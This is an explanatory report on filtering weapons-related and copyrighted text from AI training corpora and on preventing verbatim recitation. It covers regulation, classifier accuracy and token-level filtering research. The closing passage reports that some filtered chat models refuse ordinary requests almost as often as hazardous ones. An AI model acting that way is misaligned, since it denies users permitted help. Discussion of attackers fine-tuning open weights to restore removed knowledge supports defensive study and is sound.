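# Filtering hazardous and copyrighted material from AI training data, and preventing verbatim reproduction of training text

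## What models keep from their training data and what developers are asked to prevent

Filtering training data means finding and removing text that an AI model should not learn from. Developers have long filtered for quality by removing spam and gibberish. Governments and rights holders now want them to remove information that could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN information), and intellectual property such as novels, news articles, licensed databases and trade secrets. They also want finished models not to repeat protected training text word for word.

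Developers need to handle weapons information and copyrighted text differently, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any wording, while copyright protects only an author's wording and lets anyone restate the facts. Lawyers classify trade secrets as intellectual property, but they are more like weapons information in this respect, since a leaked formula does harm even when paraphrased.

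### From corpus to model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer assembles a corpus of text, much of it usually from the web, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes the whole corpus, assigning a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a".

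The model is a function f_θ: V^j → P(V), with parameters θ, that takes j tokens from the vocabulary V and returns a probability for each token in V. A separate sampling procedure uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most sampling procedures involve chance, so the same model can reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next, with no change to its parameters.

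Many developers follow pretraining with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, on selected, higher-quality data. They then fine-tune the model on examples of a particular task and use alignment training to adjust it to human preferences and usage policies. This later training turns a text predictor into a chatbot that answers some questions and declines others. Because each stage has its own data, a developer who filters only the pretraining corpus can reintroduce the same material during annealing.

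Which safeguards will hold depends on how the developer releases the model. Most commercial models run as a service. The company keeps the parameters on its own computers and can check users' prompts and the model's answers with separate software, which it can change at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run the model without the company's filters and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. Any protection for such a model therefore has to be built into the parameters.

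### Facts and passages

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement. The evidence in its complaint included a long passage in which OpenAI's GPT-4 continued a *Times* article about New York taxi medallions, the permits that allow a cab to operate. The output followed the article for paragraphs with small differences, such as "its yellow cabs" instead of "its signature yellow cabs".

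The article also reported facts. Industry leaders had inflated the price of medallions, drivers had borrowed heavily to buy them, and more than 950 had filed for bankruptcy. Suppose that OpenAI had found the only copy of the article in its corpus and deleted it before training. The model would never have met those words in that order, and the opening lines would probably have led it somewhere else. But other newspapers covered the collapse, and so did court filings and encyclopedia entries. Someone who asked what had happened to New York's taxi drivers would still have got a good answer. (If the corpus had also held a reprint or a blog that pasted in the whole text, even the recitation might have survived.)

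That is close to what a copyright owner wants, but it would be a failure for CBRN information, because the filter has to find every document from which the model could pick up the same knowledge, including textbooks and papers that nobody wrote with weapons in mind. The US standards agency NIST also noted, in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), that much of the relevant knowledge about biological and chemical threats is already public. Its worry was that language models could help people without scientific training analyse and combine that knowledge. The studies available to NIST in July 2024 had found that models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, but the models they tested are now well over two years old.

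### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms to give lawyers and engineers a shared vocabulary for recited text. In their terms, a model has memorised a piece of training data when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means, including methods that nobody has yet invented. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates such a copy in answer to a prompt, whether or not the user wanted one, and is evidence of memorisation. Extraction is regurgitation in which the user set out to obtain the copy.

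When researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it could return a slightly grainy version of one photograph from its training set, which is an example of memorisation. A user of another generator, DALL·E 3, got a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, a scene that no training image showed. Cooper and Grimmelmann count this as generalisation, although anyone would recognise the character. Such an output might still infringe somebody's rights, but a test for copied training data would not catch it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) calls for treating memorisation, a technical finding, separately from infringement, a legal one.

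The definitions do not specify how close a "near-exact" copy must be or how much text counts as a substantial portion. This was deliberate, since the argument should hold for any reasonable standard, but a published memorisation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the length and tolerance the researchers chose. Nobody can yet read stored passages directly out of a model's parameters, so researchers usually prompt the model, measure how much training text they can extract, and infer memorisation from that. The resulting rate may miss passages that the model has memorised but the researchers failed to extract.

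The prompts in the *Times*'s complaint ran from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model responded with hundreds of further words that closely matched the original articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper's lawyers had manipulated the model and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen went further and compared the model to a toothpick. If you measure a toothpick finely enough and turn the digits into letters, you can find today's front page in it. On this view, the copying lies in the prompt. The comparison fails because the instructions for finding an article in a toothpick would have to contain the article, while the prompts in the complaint did not contain the words the model added. Those words came from the model's parameters, where training had put them. Cooper and Grimmelmann's main point is that regurgitation is a symptom of memorisation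 that happened earlier. They conclude that a model is a "copy" of what it has memorised in the sense of US copyright law, but they take no position on whether the copy infringes, which is for courts to decide.

Developers can change how much a model memorises through their choices about training data and the training process. They can also put filters around a deployed model, which can keep memorised text from reaching users but leave it in the parameters.

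### What NIST suggests

The most direct official request to do all this is MG-3.1-004, one of many suggested actions in NIST's AI 600-1. NIST suggests that organisations use "reasonable measures" to search their training data for CBRN information and intellectual property, and delete what they find "where appropriate". NIST also suggests that they block, flag or otherwise respond to outputs that repeat particular training data, such as plagiarised, trademarked, patented or licensed content and trade secrets.

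The entry does not specify what share of hazardous documents a review must catch or how many matching words make an output a reproduction. It is also listed, a little oddly, under a heading about third-party resources. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can check outputs but rarely has the training data, so in practice reviewing that data falls to the firm that trained the model.

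Other entries fill in parts of the job. Organisations should:

- assess how much CBRN information and intellectual property infringement their training data contain (MS-2.6-002);
- set policies for collecting and keeping data that take account of the disclosure of CBRN information (MP-4.1-005);
- examine whether their use of proprietary data is lawful (MP-4.1-010);
- verify that they have removed duplicates from the training data (MS-2.10-003);
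- attack their own systems to see whether they give up training samples or copyrighted text (MS-2.10-001).

NIST describes the framework as intended for voluntary use, so none of this is binding. It prepared the generative AI volume under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers had no duties under the volume even before the revocation.

### What the EU requires, and what its Code adds

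The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the class that includes the large language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires them, among other things, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and mitigate that risk. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Commission lists "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as one example of such a risk.

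The Act leaves the details of how to do these things to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, a provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and others must show it by different means. The page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

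That chapter treats data filtering as one option among several. Signatories identify and analyse a model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable; if they are not, the signatory must apply mitigations and assess the model again. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists the examples: filtering and cleaning training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving access in stages, and offering tools to other companies that deploy it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise says that appropriate mitigation "can include" filtering. A signatory could therefore leave its training data unfiltered and rely on the model's refusals, provided the remaining risk was acceptable. The full assessment must take place at least before the model goes on the market, and by then pretraining is over. A developer who discovers an unacceptable risk only at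 that point would have to retrain the model on filtered data, so in practice developers have to decide whether to filter much earlier, based on the lighter evaluations that the chapter also requires during development.

Few companies face these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. One of the chapter's recitals also addresses the harm that poor filtering can do. It encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort.

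The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) is for all providers of general-purpose models. It commits signatories not to circumvent paywalls when they crawl the web, to exclude sites that authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers, to respect machine-readable opt-outs, and to accept complaints from rights holders. Measure 1.4, on recitation, commits them to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner", and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation replaces the ban.

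The third draft of the code included a commitment to reasonable efforts against the risk that a model "memorizes copyrighted training content" to the point of repeatedly producing infringing outputs, as quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The final version has no measure aimed at memorisation itself, as COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out. A company that runs its model as a service can therefore try to meet Measure 1.4 with an output filter and leave the memorised text in the model. The measure is harder for the developer of an open-weight model to satisfy, because anyone who downloads the parameters can leave the filter out.

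Peukert and Castets-Renard state that adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance" with EU copyright law. According to the Code's objectives, adherence is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with a year's grace before enforcement (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers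 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### Recall, precision and the decision threshold

Developers have to translate "reasonable" and "appropriate" into numbers before they can build a filter. NIST observes that training sets may be too large for people to vet, so developers use a classifier for most of the review. A classifier is a program that scores each document by how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer then picks a decision threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it.

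Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of one million are hazardous. At a low threshold, the filter flags 5,000 documents, of which 900 are hazardous, so recall is 90% and precision is 18%. At a higher threshold, it flags 1,000 documents, of which 700 are hazardous, so recall and precision are both 70%.

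F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.30 at the low threshold and 0.70 at the high one, so a developer who went by F1 would choose the high threshold and let 300 hazardous documents through instead of 100. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and for weapons information, missing a hazardous document may do far more harm than losing a harmless one. The low threshold, however, removes 4,100 harmless documents, about 0.4% of the corpus. This will make the model worse at medicine if they include most of the virology, but will have no noticeable effect if they are a random sample.

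## Finding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information in a training corpus

Developers must decide which documents count as hazardous before they can measure recall or precision, and NIST leaves that decision to them. It is hard because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use. For example, a paper on how a virus enters human cells is useful to a vaccine designer but could also help someone build a weapon.

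### Defining the target

Developers usually begin with written categories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a constitution, and it sets out in ordinary language which CBRN content is harmful. People or language models then apply the rules to sample documents, and the developer trains a classifier on the results. The rules also have to cover doubtful cases. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) told the language model that labelled their samples to treat any borderline text as a target for the filter, and to lean towards doing the same with technical text about COVID. They published the instructions with the categories blacked out.

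Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers use those from WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access". The questions test knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. One asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any student of gene therapy should know. The benchmark's creators also collected 24,453 papers that contain such knowledge, including those they had used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast. The datasets and questions together cost more than $200,000.

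A proxy lets researchers build and publish a filter without handling dangerous material. But the filter learns to find papers like the ones in WMDP, and a test based on WMDP questions checks little else. A forum post that explains a laboratory trick in casual language looks nothing like a journal article, yet it may be more useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need a carefully drawn boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, but they used the benchmark as their target and did not attempt to draw one.

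Nuclear weapons pose a different problem because governments classify much of the most sensitive design information. A developer's staff are generally not allowed to hold examples of it, and without examples they cannot label documents or train a classifier. If a leaked passage turns up in a web crawl, a reviewer without a security clearance has no good way to tell an accurate detail from an enthusiast's guess. The developer can filter related open literature, but it needs a government agency with cleared staff to check whether the filter catches classified information.

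### A keyword list and a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, published the most complete description of a hazardous-text filter for language models. They had to search nearly 410 million web documents, or about 500 billion tokens. Running a large model over all of them would have taken a great deal of computation, so they used a test that needed very little to choose which documents to check more carefully.

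The first,  faster test is a keyword search, which runs quickly on ordinary processors. To build the keyword list, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 15,231 of the 24,453 papers in WMDP's hazardous set and held others back for testing. They asked the model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then to judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms that were concentrated in the hazardous papers and not common across biology, which left 6,178. Software searched every document for these terms and cleared any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and left about 34.5 million.

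The second test is a classifier fine-tuned from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that scores text instead of writing it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. About 74,000 came from the WMDP collections, which consist almost entirely of scientific papers. The same knowledge can appear on the web in lectures, news stories and exam questions, so the researchers used a Llama model to rewrite papers in those forms, adding about 64,000 documents. The other 60,000 or so were real web pages that the keyword list had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had then labelled. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

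The researchers set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter kept only documents that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. With this setting, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the documents in the annealing data. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

The full pipeline used 0.83% as much computation as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. About half of that went on having Llama write synthetic training documents for the classifier, and this part does not grow with the corpus. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The share should be lower for larger models, because a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would need roughly ten times the training computation but no more filtering.

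In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data with the keyword list alone, deleting every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. For one version of the model, they also used the classifier on the annealing data to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions and were harder to teach the material later.

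On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of about 98% and a precision of between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set. These figures do not apply to the web. More than a third of the test documents were targets, a far higher share than in an ordinary crawl, and many of the harmless ones were biology papers, which are unusually hard to tell apart from targets. The researchers never measured accuracy on the actual corpus, because they would have had to label too many documents.

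The researchers looked at samples of what the filter had removed. Many were biomedical papers, as intended. But the two stages together had also removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a news report on oil prices during a COVID wave. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless too.

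The corpus and the classifier's training data were both in English, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that translation exercises may have confused the classifier for this reason. A developer who trains on dozens of languages would need keywords and labelled examples in each, or a hazardous document could pass the filter because it is in Russian. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the web's many languages among the reasons filtering is harder than it looks, along with cost, classification errors and cultural bias in deciding what is harmful.

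### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic compared five kinds of classifier for scoring documents for CBRN content, two of them in two versions. It then trained models from scratch on the filtered data.

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional (two versions) | A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the written rules and flags text that violates them | Very high |
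| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in harmful CBRN text and an ordinary model both predict the document; if the specialist does much better, the document is probably harmful | Very high |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A small model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples | Moderate |
| FastText | A simple statistical model looks at words and pairs of adjacent words | Low |
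| Named entities | Software measures how densely the document mentions items on a list of sensitive names | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it generated some. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. For harmful ones, a version of the same model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier came first with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one followed with 0.94. (The team left the named-entity list out of this test, since it covers only some kinds of harm.)

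Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier instead. Adding the named-entity list as a parallel check made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents the list matched. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter less effective, even though that classifier had the highest F1. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

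Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents, which were all answers to exam questions written by one model. A classifier that sorts those answers well may still do poorly on patents, scanned manuals and forum threads. They also suspect that harm in this field is too subtle to specify in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. The F1 scores poorly predicted which filter would work. The team found this out only by training models on the filtered data, which few developers can afford to do for every candidate filter.

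For the final comparison, the team trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered with the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering shrinks a dataset, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to CBRN, so the team drew the filtered data from a larger pool to give both models the same number of training examples. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

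Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right, and the calculation counts only what lies above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about one-third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the first 25 points is fair because they do not reflect any knowledge, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Within the stated margins, the reduction could be anything from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment shows a modest loss in a model that knew little about the subject. It does not establish how the same filter would affect a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

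At that threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general MMLU questions or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The chemistry and biology results mattered most, because the team had found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduces performance in natural science. Staff also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how many hazardous documents the filter missed.

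### Why rare targets are hard to filter

Hazardous documents are probably a tiny fraction of any web corpus, and this makes a good classifier perform much worse than its test scores suggest. If π is the share of documents that are hazardous, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags), then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless documents when hazardous ones are rare. Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents and 0.1% of them, or 400,000, are hazardous. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 380,000 hazardous documents and miss 20,000. It would also flag about 4 million of the 399.6 million harmless documents, so more than nine in ten flagged documents would be harmless.

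The developer can send every flagged document to a slower but better classifier. Suppose this second stage confirms 98% of the truly hazardous documents and clears 95% of the harmless ones.

| | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 380,000 | 372,400 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 20,000 | 27,600 |
| Harmless documents removed | 3,996,000 | 199,800 |
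| Precision | 8.7% | 65.1% |
| Recall | 95% | 93.1% |

The second stage saves almost 3.8 million harmless documents from removal but lets 7,600 more hazardous ones through. It takes little compute because it examines only about 1% of the corpus. Without the second stage, the first classifier would need a false-positive rate below one in a thousand to reach even 50% precision.

All these numbers are invented, and the second stage's are optimistic. The second stage judges only documents that the first stage flagged, which are harder to classify than average, and the two classifiers may make the same mistakes. Both tests in *Deep Ignorance* flagged the basketball article, presumably because both associated the pandemic with virology.

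*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found very low precision in a general safety classifier, which scored web text for the severity of many kinds of harm besides weapons. When researchers re-examined 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe class, only 2.7% belonged there and 61% were benign. Typical mistakes included domain registration records, source code, spam and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle chemicals. Deleting safety data sheets from a corpus would remove information that prevents accidents.

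A developer may still prefer to accept low precision. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and removed the highest-scoring documents until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. This caught 99% of the medical documents, with a precision of 45%. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, and a model can learn a good deal about a subject from a few remaining documents. Medicine is also far more common on the web than weapons information, so a CBRN filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would have much lower precision.

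Filters delete some harmless text because they keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found at least some medical tokens in about three-quarters of documents. A filter that works on whole documents must therefore either delete a lot of harmless text or let medical passages through.

Rarity also makes recall hard to check. After the first stage in the example above, about 396 million documents remain, of which 20,000 are hazardous. A reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 20,000 documents to find one miss, and perhaps two million to find a hundred. Developers can search more efficiently by sampling documents that scored just below the threshold, but they will not find hazardous documents that the classifier confidently scored low. Test-set recall, such as the 98% in *Deep Ignorance*, is therefore often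 the only figure available.

### Tracing knowledge back to its source

Data attribution is an alternative to classifying documents by subject. It estimates how much each piece of training text changed what a model can do. In *Bergson* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous papers. They calculated how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on WMDP's biology questions, then trained again without the most influential 10%. The model's loss on the questions, a measure of its error, rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10% instead.

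This avoids having to define hazardous text in words, although somebody still has to write the questions. It could also find useful passages that no expert would have thought to put in a category. But the method requires a training run before it can score anything. The run in this experiment used mostly relevant text and was less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*. For now, the method looks more suitable for improving a classifier's labels than for searching a whole corpus.

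### What developers disclose

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering, usually in a sentence or two. OpenAI has given the most specific account for a released model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, says that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN during pretraining. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Halving a dataset means the model also sees less harmless biology, and a fact that appears in many papers will probably remain in the data.

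Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering of our pre-training data" and lists the kinds of output the company wants to prevent, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech and instructions for harmful activities. The last category might cover weapons information, but the list does not mention CBRN, and a reader cannot tell whether Google looked for such information in the training data.

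O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2025 and found that none gave precise details about what the company had filtered, how it had filtered it, how much it had removed or how it had tested the result. Anthropic's study, published the same month as their review, gives some of these details for experimental models. It does not give the share of documents removed or name any released Claude model that was trained on the filtered data.

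*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists data filtering as a common way to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) includes it among five current safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

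Developers have a reason to keep some details private, because a list of sensitive terms or removed documents could show an attacker what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered-out documents. Publishing the share of a corpus that a filter removed, or the filter's recall on a labelled sample, would help an attacker very little. Outsiders need such figures most when a developer publishes a model's parameters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing parameters.

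## Removing flagged documents, tokens or parameters

After a classifier flags hazardous text, the simplest option is to delete every document that contains any. A finer filter deletes only the flagged tokens. Developers can also train the model on all the text, steer what it learns from the hazardous parts into a small set of parameters, and then delete those parameters.

### Whole documents

Researchers often replace deleted documents with other text, which can make the model slightly better at unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They deleted the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, and trained for the same number of steps on what remained. On culture, geography and history, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one would have with about 10% more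 computation.

Deleting the biology articles also set the model back in the neighbouring sciences of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, by the equivalent of 7% of its training computation. Because articles in those fields contain some biology, the researchers also tried deleting all of them. The setback in those fields rose to 67%, while the setback in biology rose only from 95% to 96%.

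Deleting whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used a classifier that flagged 18% of the documents in a corpus of educational web pages as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering tokens. They chose medicine as the knowledge to remove because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous capabilities, and they wanted to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health or psychology.

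Labels for single tokens are hard to find, so the researchers took them from the inside of another model. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, its activations, in which many ideas are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of features. Many features respond to one recognisable subject, such as drug research. The labelling took three steps:

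1. The researchers started with a published sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
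3. They extended the label to any adjacent token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This way, the label can cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample this way and used it to train a classifier that needs far less. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one reading backwards, with a linear classifier on top. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" may be about medicine or computer security, depending on the words around it. On held-out web pages, it reached an F1 of 0.89. A classifier built the same way on ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, reached 0.81.

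The classifier must process every token in the corpus. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. By that rule of thumb, this classifier would add one or two per cent to the computation needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model, and a smaller percentage for a larger one.

The developer can then apply loss masking to the flagged tokens or remove them. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context, but the training algorithm ignores its predictions of them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a hidden marker, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may learn something about medicine from reading the flagged words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

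### What a compute slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, they report that token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

To calculate a slowdown, they trained a model on filtered data with an amount of computation C_f and measured its loss on medical text. They then estimated C_b, the computation that a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss:

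slowdown = C_f / C_b

A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more data, so computation rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

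That is smaller than the smallest model in their main series, so the 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line beyond the data and is better read as "very large" than as a precise figure. The researchers also removed unrelated tokens from their test articles. Complete articles include a lot of ordinary English, which filtering leaves alone, so testing on them would probably give a lower number. The slowdown also doesn't measure the effort an attacker needs, because an attacker can start from the finished model and add only the missing medical knowledge.

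Token filtering also did better than document filtering in more direct comparisons. The researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered by each method, varying the thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of the corpus. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently preserved more biology ability. On two benchmarks of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance with either kind of filter. The models also had to write answers to common health questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The difference between the filters was clearer on this test. The token-filtered models scored at most about a tenth as high as the unfiltered model for correctness, while document filtering lowered scores less.

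*DETER*, in a separate comparison, found a less favorable trade-off for token filtering. For its models with about one billion parameters, the document and token filters each removed 20% of the tokens. Token filtering reduced medical ability far more, but it also reduced biology ability more. This would be expected if half of the text in flagged documents is harmless, because a token filter that removes the same amount of text would remove much more medical text. A developer should therefore compare the two methods at an equal loss of hazardous knowledge rather than at an equal share of the corpus removed.

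### Labels with errors

Token filtering is sensitive to mistakes. The final classifier's labels differed from the sparse autoencoder's on 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels were also imperfect. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors greatly reduced the slowdown. Further errors had a smaller effect.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold for flagging text. In experiments, this worked better as models grew, because a larger model can use the remaining text to learn the subjects it should keep. But the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

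Labels do not have to be very detailed. A token classifier trained on document labels, with every token given the label of its document, filtered almost as well as one trained on token labels. This matters for weapons information, because an expert can judge a document much more easily than each word in it. In another test, a small, weak classifier supplied the labels for training a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one that supplied its labels, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the weak one.

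Models whose filtering began 40% of the way through pretraining showed roughly a tenth of the slowdown of models filtered from the start, so filtering only the later data is much less effective.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

The researchers compared filtering with RMU, a common unlearning method that trains a finished model so that its activations become random on text from the domain to be forgotten and stay the same on other text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Before this fine-tuning, the unlearned model was much worse at medicine than any of the others, so a low score after unlearning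 is a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

In *DETER*, token filtering had a smaller advantage. At one billion parameters, the token-filtered model caught up after 230,000 tokens of medical papers and the document-filtered one after 100,000. The researchers also tried taking one training step in the opposite direction after every 50 ordinary steps, using the deleted documents with the most medical content, to make the model worse at predicting them. Catching up then took 2.09 million tokens, still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and general performance changed little.

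Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes refusals harder to train, since a model that knows nothing about a hazardous subject may not recognise the questions it should decline. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

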